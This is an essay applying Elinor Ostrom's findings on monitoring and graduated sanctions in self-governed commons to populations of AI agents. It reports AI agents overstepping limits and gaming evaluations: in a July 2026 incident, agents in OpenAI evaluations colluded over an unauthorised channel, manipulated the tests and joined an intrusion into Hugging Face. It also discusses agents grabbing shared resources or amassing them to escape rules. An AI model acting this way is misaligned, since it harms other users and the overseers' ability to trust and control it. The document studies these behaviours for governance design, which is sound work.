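# Monitoring and graduated sanctions in self-governed commons as a template for AI agent populations

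## The commons problem and the question about AI agents

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that is hard to fence off and that shrinks as people use it, such as a fishery, forest, pasture, groundwater basin or irrigation canal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying them. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture in economics, Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by how much one person's use leaves less for everyone else and how hard it is to keep people out. A loaf of bread is a private good because it feeds only whoever eats it and its owner can easily keep it from others. A weather forecast is a public good because it reaches everybody and nobody uses it up. A fishery is a commons because the fish that one boat lands are gone for the other boats, and keeping other boats away is expensive.

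This combination gives each user a reason to take too much. Suppose ten herders share a pasture that already carries as many cows as it can feed. One more cow brings its owner 100 a year in milk and meat, but it eats grass that the other animals needed. That damage comes to 150 a year, or 15 per herder. The owner gains 100, bears 15 of the damage and ends up 85 ahead. The other nine lose 135 between them, so the group is 50 worse off. If all ten herders add a cow, each gains 100 and loses 150, which leaves each of them 50 worse off. But a herder who held back while the other nine added a cow would lose 135 instead of 50.

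More generally, suppose an extra unit is worth *g* to the user who takes it and does total damage *c*, shared equally among *n* users. The user gains by taking it whenever *g* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group as a whole loses whenever *g* is less than *c*. The commons problem arises when *g* is between *c*/*n* and *c*, a range that widens as the number of users grows.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this reasoning famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He put the herdsman's gain from one more animal at nearly +1 and his loss at "only a fraction of -1", and concluded that every herdsman will keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. He saw two solutions: private property for resources that people can divide, and coercion for those they cannot, such as air and flowing water. By coercion he meant laws or taxes that make the harmful act more expensive than restraint. He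 had no faith in appeals to conscience, because a voluntary tax would favour people without a conscience.

The only coercion Hardin recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which gives users a larger role than his reputation suggests. But his examples were taxes, parking fines and laws against bank robbery, which all depend on a state, and many readers concluded that someone outside the group has to step in.

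### Ostrom's reply and the eight principles

Hardin's pasture was open to all, but many real commons are not, because their users have worked out who may take what. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries, including irrigation communities in Spain, alpine pastures in Switzerland and village forests in Japan. Anthropologists, historians and engineers had described individual cases, but few theorists had noticed. In the 1980s Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies and coded the ones with enough detail, which covered 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well, a larger share than among the 12 that government agencies ran.

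However, eleven of the fishing groups had no organisation, and Hardin's prediction was fairly accurate where users did not know one another and could not communicate.

The successes were still a puzzle for economic theory. Writing rules, watching the neighbours and punishing offenders all take effort, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so each user would rather leave the work to someone else. This is the second-order free-rider problem. On the standard assumptions, people who cannot solve the first-order problem should fail at this one too. Yet Ostrom's chapter in the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) reports that some users, though she stresses not all, put time into devising workable rules. They keep those rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, so long as they believe that most of the others do. They also take on the burden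 of watching one another and punishing rule-breakers.

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom condensed the long-lived cases into eight design principles:

1. Boundaries are clear: people know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Costs match benefits: rules fit local conditions, and users who receive more also contribute more.
3. Users have a say: most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
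4. **Monitoring: users, or people who answer to them, check the resource and what each user takes.**
5. **Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.**
6. Disputes have a forum: users can settle conflicts quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The state leaves room: government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested enterprises: in a large system, local bodies sit inside bigger ones that handle what crosses local boundaries.**

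The three in bold make up the policing side of these institutions, and the question about AI agents turns mainly on them.

Ostrom presented the principles as regularities she had found in surviving cases. She recounts in the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy chapter that she first spent weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics to find the specific rules that successful communities had in common, and felt like "a dope" for not finding them. Her team had recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how users may harvest it. Because the rules associated with success differed from place to place, she looked instead for broader features that the lasting systems shared and the failed ones lacked. She did not suppose that the fishers and irrigators had these principles in mind.

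Later studies mostly support the list. Ostrom cites a review by Michael Cox and two colleagues of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems have most of the principles and that failed systems do not. This is good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence that applying the principles in a new setting will produce a lasting institution, and Ostrom herself warned against using them as blueprints. She also distinguished why some institutions last, which the principles address, from why users organise in the first place, which depends on factors such as the size of the group and how much its members need the resource. Anyone who sets up rules for a population of AI agents faces both questions at once.

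### AI agents as users of a commons

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents built on large language models as running a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model takes in the result before planning the next step. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it.

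Agents already share scarce resources. The most obvious is computing capacity. When many agents run jobs on the same machines, one agent's heavy job delays the others. Similarly, when a company's agents share a prepaid allowance of calls to an outside service (API credits), one agent's heavy use leaves less for the rest. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes a third case, in which one agent fills a shared database with redundant text and every other agent that searches it gets worse results and pays more per query. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls such shared tools and finite resources "artificial commons".

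Agents can also crowd resources that people use. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. They expect the same pressure on communication networks, web services and roads, and warn that without some way of governing the agents, a few powerful actors could end up with most of the access.

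Access to digital resources is often easier to restrict than access to a fishery. Whoever runs the servers can give each agent a quota and cut off any agent that exceeds it, and where that works, little of the commons problem remains. How often it works depends on who is in charge, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Ostrom's cases are most useful in the second and third settings, where no single party can set the quotas.

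There is a general reason to expect AI agents to push against whatever limits exist. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same drives, including a drive to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the broader idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Agents that prove theorems, sell shoes or manage pension funds have different purposes, but each can do its job better with more computing capacity, money and data, even if it doesn't value these things for their own sake. The argument describes a tendency and applies most strongly to agents with open-ended goals; an agent that only has to book one flight needs few resources. This tendency can lead to resource grabbing, which means taking more of a shared resource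 than the rules allow, or amassing resources in order to escape the rules.

### The proposal that agents police one another

An agent that acquires resources only as a means has a reason to stop as soon as grabbing them sets back its goal. Under the proposed remedy, other agents could detect and punish grabbing so that it no longer helps the agent reach its goal. In the pasture example, an extra cow leaves its owner 85 ahead, so if the neighbours notice every extra cow, any penalty above 85 removes the profit. If the detection probability, the chance that they notice a given violation and can prove it, is only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 340.

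AI agents are plausible monitors because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, a capable system could produce so many interactions that human checks become impractical. Several groups have discussed ideas close to mutual policing, and they differ mostly over who should enforce the rules.

Tomašev and colleagues would leave enforcement largely to the marketplace where agents deal with one another. An agent would deposit a stake before taking on a high-consequence task and lose it if an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The market would quickly block agents that breach trust. If one group of agents monopolised resources, the market would first raise fees or slow access for particular agents and, at the extreme, halt all non-essential activity. These steps look much like graduated sanctions, and the design's separate sub-markets, each with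 its own restrictions, somewhat resemble Ostrom's nesting. But the users in Ostrom's cases helped write the rules and usually chose the monitors, whereas Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring from the agents so that they cannot game it. In *Institutional AI* (2026), too, the system's designer is in charge, and would set sanctions that make compliance each agent's best choice whatever its internal preferences.

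Others give the agents themselves a larger role. Hammond and colleagues discuss methods by which agents reward or penalise one another directly, as well as collectively enforced norms, though they noted in early 2025 that the methods had so far been limited to fairly simple learning agents. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics and one of their co-authors, has argued that AI agents should be able to recognise a social penalty, work out which act prompted it and change their behaviour, and that they should help enforce norms on others. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) formally models a version of this. In the model, agents that enforce a norm trade with one another, and a deviant agent may be able to trade only with other deviants. The paper concludes that developers should train agents to recognise bad behaviour and explain to other agents what is wrong with it. The results concern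 idealised agents, so they show that such a population could hold together but provide little evidence about whether today's systems would behave that way.

Even writers sympathetic to this approach see hazards. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes agents that judge and sanction their peers by observed compliance, and warns that without oversight such a system may shut out agents merely for not conforming. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists cascades of punishment among the likely failures. It proposes institutions that keep sanctions intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and explicitly does not call for more punishment.

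*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes the most direct use of Ostrom. It takes her work as one foundation for governing populations of agents, but treats principles drawn from human institutions as hypotheses to test. A penalty may have little effect on an agent that its operator can copy or replace, whereas people in a village have lasting identities and reputations.

Törnberg opens with an incident that raises a different doubt. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents took part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, where each was supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluations. Around 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked. These agents could easily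 exchange information about what others were doing, which is much of what a monitor needs. But fishers report a cheat because they want fish to be there next year, and it is not obvious what would give agents like these a comparable stake in the rules.

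## How users of a commons watch one another

A fisher who wants there to be fish next year wants cheats to be caught, but would rather someone else did it. This is a second-order free-rider problem, and rewarding the people who monitor doesn't remove it. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who pointed out that if a trade union rewards members for ostracising a colleague who refuses to join, someone has to provide the rewards, which creates a third-order problem.

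The ten herders from the earlier example would have trouble finding a volunteer to patrol. Suppose a season of patrols costs the herder who makes them 40 in lost time and stops one neighbour from adding a cow. The nine herders who keep the rules, including the patroller, each avoid a loss of 15, or 135 in total, so the patrols are well worth making for them as a group. But the patroller loses 40 to save 15 and ends up 25 worse off. More generally, if an offence does damage *c*, shared equally among *n* users, and preventing it costs *k*, a user who cares only about her own return will prevent it only when *c*/*n* > *k*. If watching also brings her a private benefit *r*, the condition becomes *c*/*n* + *r* > *k*.

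In economic theory, the owner of a firm or the ruler of a state keeps whatever surplus is left over, and so has good reason to catch people who break the rules. Users of a commons have nobody in that position. They could bring in an outside enforcer, but the enforcer would also need a reason to watch. If nobody watches, a promise to keep the rules is hard to believe, and there is little point in writing rules.

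Yet in every long-lived commons Ostrom examined in the book, users put real effort into monitoring. She concluded that monitoring must burden them less, or benefit them more, than the theory implied. Her cases suggest that both are true, in large part because of the users' own rules.

### Waiting for water in Valencia

In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written rules for sharing water, many of which were already old. Farmers there have met ever since to revise their rules and choose officials. When Ostrom wrote, the River Turia fed eight main canals serving about 16,000 hectares, and more than four-fifths of the farms were smaller than one hectare. The region gets little rain, so a farmer who misses water at the wrong time can lose a crop.

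When water is seasonally low, which is the usual condition, the farmers on a channel take turns in a fixed order, generally from its head to its tail. When the water reaches a farm, the farmer opens his gate and takes what his crops need. He has no time limit, but he may not waste water, and if he isn't ready he has to wait for the next round. He can't know exactly how long the farmers ahead of him will take, so as his turn approaches he finds work to do near the canal, where he can easily see what they are doing. Because he has to be there anyway, watching them takes almost no extra effort.

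The effect is stronger still in irrigation systems that instead give each farmer a fixed period. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to run over, and the next one would like to start early, but each prevents the other from cheating by being present. Water taken after a turn ends comes first out of the next farmer's turn, so the person best placed to notice the theft also loses most by it. The watcher's loss is then close to the whole of *c* rather than a small share of it, and *k* is close to zero. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey get a similar result by rotating through the fishing sites, since a boat at the wrong site is likely to meet the boat assigned there that day.

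Neighbours can't see everything, so the Valencian canals also have ditch-riders, who patrol them regularly. The farmers elect a syndic, who must own and farm land served by the canal, to run it and supervise the ditch-riders. The farmers pay for the syndic and the ditch-riders, watch them, and can bring a complaint against any of them, or against a neighbour, before a weekly water court. A syndic who shares out water unfairly risks his reputation and his job.

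This scrutiny matters because an official may have his own reasons to do the work badly. In medieval times, the farmers on one of the canals gave the post of syndic to whoever offered to run the canal for three years at the lowest price. Each bidder had to work out how many guards he would need. The winner could presumably have saved money by hiring fewer, but farmers standing beside the canal would have noticed quickly.

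In some other commons, monitors lose their posts for breaking the rules themselves. Ostrom mentions a "beaver boss" among the Cree of James Bay in Canada who had to step down because he had left his traps out after the season ended.

### Mountain patrols in Japan

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied how the villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka guarded the mountain forests and meadows they held in common. The villages kept the mountain closed except at set times. Anyone found there at another time was obviously breaking the rules, so a guard didn't have to measure how much grass or timber the person had taken. Users who write their own rules can learn from experience which ones are easy to enforce, and Ostrom thought this was an important reason why they can monitor each other with little effort.

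Most of the villages hired "detectives", who rode out every day in pairs to look for intruders. Some villages regarded this as one of the most prestigious jobs open to a young man, while others rotated all eligible men through it. One village had no detectives and allowed anybody to report an offence.

A detective who caught someone breaking the rules could demand cash and sake, and keep them. Detectives collected the most just before the official opening day for harvesting a particular plant, when impatient villagers were most likely to enter early.

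On the permitted days, villagers often harvested together. To gather winter fodder, each household sent one adult, and the harvesters in each zone lined up at one end and cut their way to the other in step. They stayed in line for safety, because they were swinging large sickles, but working side by side also made it hard for anyone to cut extra unnoticed. The village then divided the grass into equal shares and assigned them by lot.

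Paying guards with money taken from offenders avoids the third-order problem of who provides the funds, since no law-abiding user has to contribute. In the irrigation district of Castellón, north of Valencia, the accuser received a third of each fine in the fifteenth century. But such rewards shrink as people behave better, and the fines at Castellón were small to begin with. Prestige and regular wages don't have that drawback. Some systems pay their guards a share of the crop at the end of the year, which gives them much the same interest in good management as an owner.

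### What a monitor learns

Watching also produces information, and Ostrom argued that earlier theorists had overlooked how valuable this information is to the person who collects it. Her argument builds on the political scientist Margaret Levi's account of why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers choose to pay, in the sense that nobody forces them to at the time. But they know that the state punishes evaders it catches, and they pay willingly only while they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that most other people are paying too. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. Punishment supports it by deterring dishonest taxpayers and by reassuring honest ones that they are not the only people paying.

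Levi usually had a state in mind as the enforcer, but the users of a commons have to enforce the rules themselves, and each needs to know whether the others are complying. Many game-theory models of repeated cooperation assume that everybody already knows what everybody else did in the previous round, whereas in an irrigation district or a forest someone has to go and check.

A user who patrols a commons learns something useful even when she catches nobody, though on the older view her effort would seem wasted. She learns that the others are keeping the rules, so she can keep them too without feeling like a fool. If she does find an offender, she learns whether he was desperate or greedy, and whether the offence is a one-off or part of a pattern. This helps her decide what to do next. Ostrom describes the resulting commitment as conditional, meaning that a user will follow the rules, except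 in dire emergencies, if the others do the same. Users who have made this commitment have a reason to check on one another, at least from time to time.

Users' curiosity about one another probably explains occasional checking better than a full schedule of patrols. News travels fast in a village, so users can often learn what a patrol found without helping with it. This may be why the Spanish and Japanese communities also created paid or compulsory monitoring positions.

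Conditional cooperation is also less fragile than some models imply. In those models, a single offence sets off retaliation that permanently ends cooperation. But McKean found that in a Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost all the villagers were sneaking into the commons at night to cut trees they weren't allowed to cut, and almost all of them knew the others were doing it too. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they expected the trouble to pass. The villagers tried to limit what they stole, and the commons survived.

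The village of Shiwa could tolerate much less rule-breaking during a severe drought, when one farmer who broke open a dike could seriously harm the rest. Even the guards were strongly tempted to do it. Every adult man therefore joined the patrols each night until the emergency was over, so that they could all watch one another.

### Counting thefts at Castellón

Evidence of how well people kept the rules of a commons several centuries ago is rare, but Castellón's books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards began about two-thirds of the cases and farmers began the rest. Ostrom, who had ridden with police officers in high-crime districts of American cities, was amazed that the guards managed more than one fine a day.

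Most of the fines were for carelessness or damage, such as flooding a road or wasting water. The other 42%, about 185 in the first year and 210 in the second, were for offences that gave the farmer water he had no right to.

Ostrom turned this into a rate by estimating how often farmers could have stolen water. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If the rotation took around two weeks, each household had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or 25,000 in total. Two hundred recorded thefts is 0.8% of that total.

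That figure covers only thefts that somebody noticed and recorded. The true rate is the recorded rate divided by the probability of detection, which can't be measured from the books because unnoticed thefts left no entry. Ostrom pointed out that even if the true number were four times the recorded number, farmers would still have resisted temptation about 97% of the time. The table extends her calculation to lower detection probabilities.

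| Share of thefts detected | Thefts per year | Share of chances taken | Thefts per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 4 | 800 | 3.2% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 8% | 2 |
| 1 in 50 | 10,000 | 40% | 10 |

Compliance would still have been over 90% if the guards and neighbours had missed nine thefts out of ten. It would have been poor only if they had missed nearly all of them, which is hard to believe when the guards were so busy and neighbours short of water had every reason to complain. Ostrom estimated that about a third of the irrigators encountered a guard in a year, so they had regular reminders that someone was watching.

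The number of chances to steal is much less certain. Ostrom counted one per household for each rotation, but in a wet spell a farmer might have had no reason to steal. If water was worth stealing for only half the year, the recorded rate doubles to 1.6%. But a thief could also have opened his gate on any night between turns, which would mean far more than 25 chances a year and a lower rate. The last column of the table doesn't depend on the number of chances, and the record there looks good but less extraordinary. The average household was caught stealing water once every five years, and if three thefts in four went unnoticed, it stole a little less than once a year.

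### Tests in forests and irrigation systems

Ostrom's cases show that users can keep up monitoring for centuries, but not whether monitoring made the institutions last, because the same communities also had clear boundaries, a say in the rules and a way of settling disputes. Researchers have since compared larger numbers of communities, and more recently some have introduced monitoring in randomly chosen ones.

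*Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005) uses data from an international research programme on forests and their users. An earlier conference version, covering 178 user groups, compared how regularly members monitored one another and punished offenders with the users' own assessments of how their forest had changed. Among the 138 groups in one comparison, 60% of those that enforced their rules frequently had a forest in good condition (30 of 50), against 28% of those that enforced them sporadically (25 of 88). The gap was large whether or not a group's members cooperated a lot in other ways.

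This is a correlation, and the cause could run in either direction, since people may be more willing to guard a forest that is still worth guarding. Among groups with regular meetings and officials, 65% of those with frequent enforcement had a good forest, compared with 56% of those with sporadic enforcement. That difference could easily be due to chance, which weakens the study's conclusion that enforcement matters more than everything else. In a regression on several factors, with only 71 groups in the sample, enforcement came closest to statistical significance but did not reach it.

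*Forest commons and local enforcement* supports the general pattern with data from nine countries. It reports that forests were more likely to regenerate where local enforcement was stronger, even after allowing for forest size, group size and how much people depended on the forest. The data come from the same research programme, though, so they don't confirm the pattern fully independently.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes Wai Fung Lam's study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. The systems that farmers governed themselves often had dams of mud, trees and stones, yet they were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food than government systems in comparable conditions. But farmers who run their own system usually also choose the monitors, write the rules and punish offenders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of monitoring.

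In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied who does the watching in 49 Ethiopian groups that managed forests in common. They had members play a game for money, in which each player was paired with an anonymous partner and said how much he would put into a joint pot for each amount the partner might put in. A free rider gives nothing whatever the partner does, while a conditional cooperator gives more when the partner gives more, much as Levi's taxpayers do, even though keeping the money would pay better. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, which the researchers attribute partly to these members' willingness to spend time on monitoring.

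Rustagi later asked in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management* whether conditional cooperators are enough on their own. Cattle were the main threat to these forests because they eat young trees, and 46% of the groups banned grazing for two to five months a year. The number of young trees ranged from 13 to more than 165 per hectare across groups. Groups with both a grazing ban and many conditional cooperators did best. Conditional cooperators made no clear difference without a ban, and a ban without conditional cooperators was, if anything, associated with fewer trees.

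Monitoring appears to link the two. Conditional cooperators in groups with grazing rules spent twice as much time monitoring the forest as those in groups without such rules. They also thought it almost certain that someone who damaged the forest would be punished.

Nobody assigned the rules or the people at random, so some other difference between the groups could still explain the result. Rustagi checked for this by comparing two kinds of young trees. The combination of rules and conditional cooperators was associated with more young broadleaf trees, which cattle like to eat, but with no difference in young conifers, which cattle avoid. Better soil or a wetter hillside would probably have helped both.

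### Trials that introduced monitoring

The best evidence that monitoring itself changes behaviour comes from a set of coordinated experiments in six countries. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, assigned community monitoring at random to 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Purohit's brief of the same title, written for the research network EGAP, gives the details of each trial:

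| Country | Resource | Communities with monitoring | Communities without | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 | Deforestation |
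| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

In each country, partner organisations selected, trained and paid local monitors, who checked the resource for a year or slightly longer. The communities then received the findings through leaflets, posters or meetings. Across the six trials, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and users became somewhat more satisfied and better informed. The effects were largest where overuse had been most serious.

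This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons above, but the trials differed from what the Valencians do. Outsiders started the programmes and paid the monitors, so the users didn't have to solve the second-order free-rider problem themselves. Penalties were also not among the elements the trials shared. The results suggest that watching and reporting have some effect even without a system of punishment. They don't show how much larger the effect would be with one, or whether the monitoring would continue once the payments stopped.

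*Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* reports that some communities in the Peruvian trial already had traditional citizen patrols, but that these suffered from free riding and were slow to discover forest clearing. Paid monitors who received satellite deforestation alerts replaced the patrols, and people came to see the monitors as authorities. Tree loss fell on average over two years, though the estimate was too imprecise to say by how much. Purohit reports that people in the Peruvian communities became less inclined to look after the forest themselves, while people in Liberia became more inclined to do so. Paying a few people to watch may have encouraged the others in Peru to leave the job to them, although Slough and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in the communities' existing institutions. The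 main threat in Peru also came from outsiders, so users there were guarding a boundary more than watching one another.

Mongabay's *Community patrols can slash environmental crime by 80%* (2025) reports far more dramatic results from two reserves in the Brazilian Amazon. More than 200 trained residents made nearly 20,000 patrols there between 2003 and 2013, and environmental crime fell by as much as 80%. The figure appears to come from records kept over the decade, not from a randomised comparison, so it may partly reflect other changes in the reserves. Offenders may also have learned to avoid the patrols, in which case recorded crime would have fallen faster than actual crime.

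Monitoring took hold in all of the six trials except the one on groundwater in north-eastern Brazil. In the other five countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter of the year. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell during the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* attributes this partly to difficulty coordinating local leaders and residents, and partly to physical obstacles to measuring the water. The partner organisations also had a weaker local presence than in the other countries, and their measuring devices didn't work in every community. Brazilian villagers could not see how much water was left underground as easily as a Valencian farmer can see a neighbour's open gate from the canal bank.

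## Why first penalties are small and later ones are not

People in the long-lived commons punished rule-breakers as well as watching for them, and what surprised Ostrom was how little a first offence cost.

In the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, written codes set penalties that rose with the offender's past behaviour. A detective settled an occasional offence quietly, in return for the customary cash and sake. The village kept whatever the offender had cut, and held his tools and horse until he paid a separate fine. The fine ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily he made amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and finally banishment from the village, which the villagers used only occasionally.

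Enforcers could also adapt a penalty when they had some sympathy for the offenders. A former detective in Hirano told McKean that he once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on a closed part of the mountain. They needed the poles for trellises and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. They still had to pay, but the money went to the village school.

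The rules at Castellón allowed heavy fines, and the syndic had a reason to set them high because he kept two-thirds of each one. But farmers usually paid a few pennies at most. The amount depended on how serious the offence was, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. Ostrom doesn't mention fines that rose for repeat offences, so Castellón is better evidence for mild penalties than for escalating ones.

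Two-thirds of the people fined in Castellón in a year appear in the book only once. Chance alone would produce a similar pattern, so this is not evidence that a fine of a few pennies reformed them. If 441 fines had fallen at random on 1,000 households, about 80% of the households that paid any fine would have paid just one. Castellón therefore had more repeat offenders than chance would predict. They account for roughly three-fifths of all the cases; 41% of them had two cases and 12% had more than five. In 1486 one man faced 13 accusations of theft and made five himself, mostly in a feud between two families.

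Most farmers rarely broke the rules, but a few did so often. A guard who catches a farmer for the first time can't easily tell which kind he has caught.

### The case for a mild start

In Ostrom's explanation, a farmer who normally keeps the rules may open his gate early because his crop will die before his next turn. The neighbour who catches him could be in the same position next year, and would want some understanding then. A small fine reminds the farmer that the rule matters. Everyone will hear about the violation, so he also loses some of his reputation for reliability, which he can regain only by keeping the rules from then on.

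A heavy fine on someone with an unusual problem may leave him resentful and less willing to comply in future. It can also make the guards' work harder. Ostrom thought the low fines at Castellón kept the guards from deeply antagonising the mostly law-abiding farmers.

An offender who is caught also learns that the guards would probably catch anyone else who tried the same thing, which makes him more confident that his neighbours are complying. Quasi-voluntary compliance depends on that confidence, which a fine of a few pennies can support as well as a large one.

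These reasons weaken when the same person keeps offending. Each repeat makes an emergency a less likely explanation, and other users may start to copy him. Ostrom expected monitors to raise the penalty then, to stop the offender and deter imitators.

Her argument fits the cases, but the cases include no comparable villages that fined first offenders heavily, so we can't tell from them how such villages would have fared.

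### Why economists favoured large fines

The economist Gary Becker reached a different conclusion in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. In his theory, a person deciding whether to break a law compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A 30% chance of a fine of 17 and a 3% chance of a fine of 170 both have an expected cost of 5.1, so they should deter a person who is indifferent to risk equally well. But catching people takes labour, while a fine only transfers money, so it is cheaper to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. A village that followed this advice would dismiss most of its guards and impose ruinous fines on the few thieves it caught.

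The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that severe penalties for minor offences remove the reason to avoid worse ones. If a farmer faces banishment for taking ten minutes of water, he may as well take a whole night's. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to stop at the smaller offence. It explains why penalties should rise with seriousness, but not why a second theft of ten minutes should carry a heavier penalty than the first.

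One possible reason for small first penalties is that the person punished may be innocent. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) cites theoretical work on criminal law in which heavier penalties for repeat offenders are the best policy, partly because of wrongful convictions and learning. If courts sometimes convict innocent people, a second conviction is stronger evidence of guilt than a first, because the same innocent person is unlikely to be wrongly convicted twice.

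Becker's recommendation has another weakness if people become less willing to punish as the penalty grows. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models judges who are unsure whether a suspect broke the rule, and in the model they punish less often when the fine is larger. The economist James Andreoni had argued in 1991 that this reluctance could be strong enough that raising a penalty would lower the expected penalty. For example, if trebling a fine from 17 to 51 cuts the chance of punishment from 30% to 10%, the expected fine stays at 5.1, and any larger drop in that chance would reduce it. A guard who must keep living beside the offender probably has more reason to hesitate than a judge does.

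### What a user stands to lose

Becker's comparison covers a single offence. In a commons, the user returns next season, and a penalty can make later seasons worth less to him, so a token fine can be part of a strong deterrent.

Suppose a user earns *y* in a season if he keeps the rules and *y* + *g* if he breaks them. He is on rung *k* of the group's ladder of penalties. If he breaks the rules, the group catches him with probability *p*. If caught, he pays a fine *F*ₖ and moves to rung *k* + 1. Otherwise he stays on rung *k*. Let *W*ₖ be the total value to him, over this and all later seasons, of being a member on rung *k*, and let *d* be the discount factor, which is the value to him today of one unit of income next season.

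If he keeps the rules, he can expect

*y* + *dW*ₖ

and if he breaks them, he can expect

*y* + *g* − *pF*ₖ + *d*[(1 − *p*)*W*ₖ + *pW*ₖ₊₁].

Subtracting the first from the second shows that he does better by breaking the rules when

*g* > *p*[*F*ₖ + *d*(*W*ₖ − *W*ₖ₊₁)].

The deterrent, on the right-hand side, contains the fine and the fall in the value of his membership, each multiplied by the chance that the group catches him.

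In an invented example, a user earns 10 a season, theft gains him another 5, and the group catches three thefts in ten. The group fines him 1 the first time it catches him and excludes him for good the second time. His discount factor is 0.95, and exclusion leaves him with nothing.

If a user who already has one offence on his record keeps the rules from now on, his membership is worth 10/(1 − 0.95), or 200. The deterrent against another theft is 0.3 × 0.95 × 200 = 57, far more than the 5 he would gain, so he complies.

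A user with a clean record is in a different position. If he steals until the group catches him and then complies, the value of his membership is given by

*W*₁ = 15 − 0.3 + 0.95(0.7*W*₁ + 0.3 × 200),

which comes to about 214. The deterrent is 0.3 × [1 + 0.95 × (214 − 200)], or about 4.3. This is less than 5, so he steals. Only 0.3 of the deterrent comes from the fine. The other 4 comes from losing his cheap first offence, since after using it up he can't steal again without risking his membership.

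On these numbers, a purely selfish user steals an average of 3.3 times, gets caught, and never steals again. A first fine of about 17 would have deterred him from stealing at all, because 0.3 × 17 is just over 5. The mild first penalty is therefore a mistake if deterrence is its only purpose.

### The price of leniency

The calculation changes when honest users sometimes break a rule by accident. Suppose the group catches each honest user doing this once every 50 seasons on average. The table compares three ladders, each with a fine of 1 for every offence before the one that leads to exclusion. Offences stay on the record permanently, and the selfish user in the last column never breaks a rule by accident.

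| When the group excludes a user | Honest users excluded within 20 seasons | Average thefts by a selfish user before he stops |
|---|---|---|
| First offence caught | 33% | 0 |
| Second offence caught | 6% | 3.3 |
| Third offence caught | 0.7% | 6.7 |

Excluding people for a first offence deters selfish users completely, but the group loses a third of its honest members within 20 seasons. A single warning prevents most of those losses but allows 3.3 thefts per selfish user. A second warning allows another 3.3 thefts and prevents far fewer losses of honest members. When a theft does little lasting damage, one warning is probably worthwhile, but a long series of them is harder to justify.

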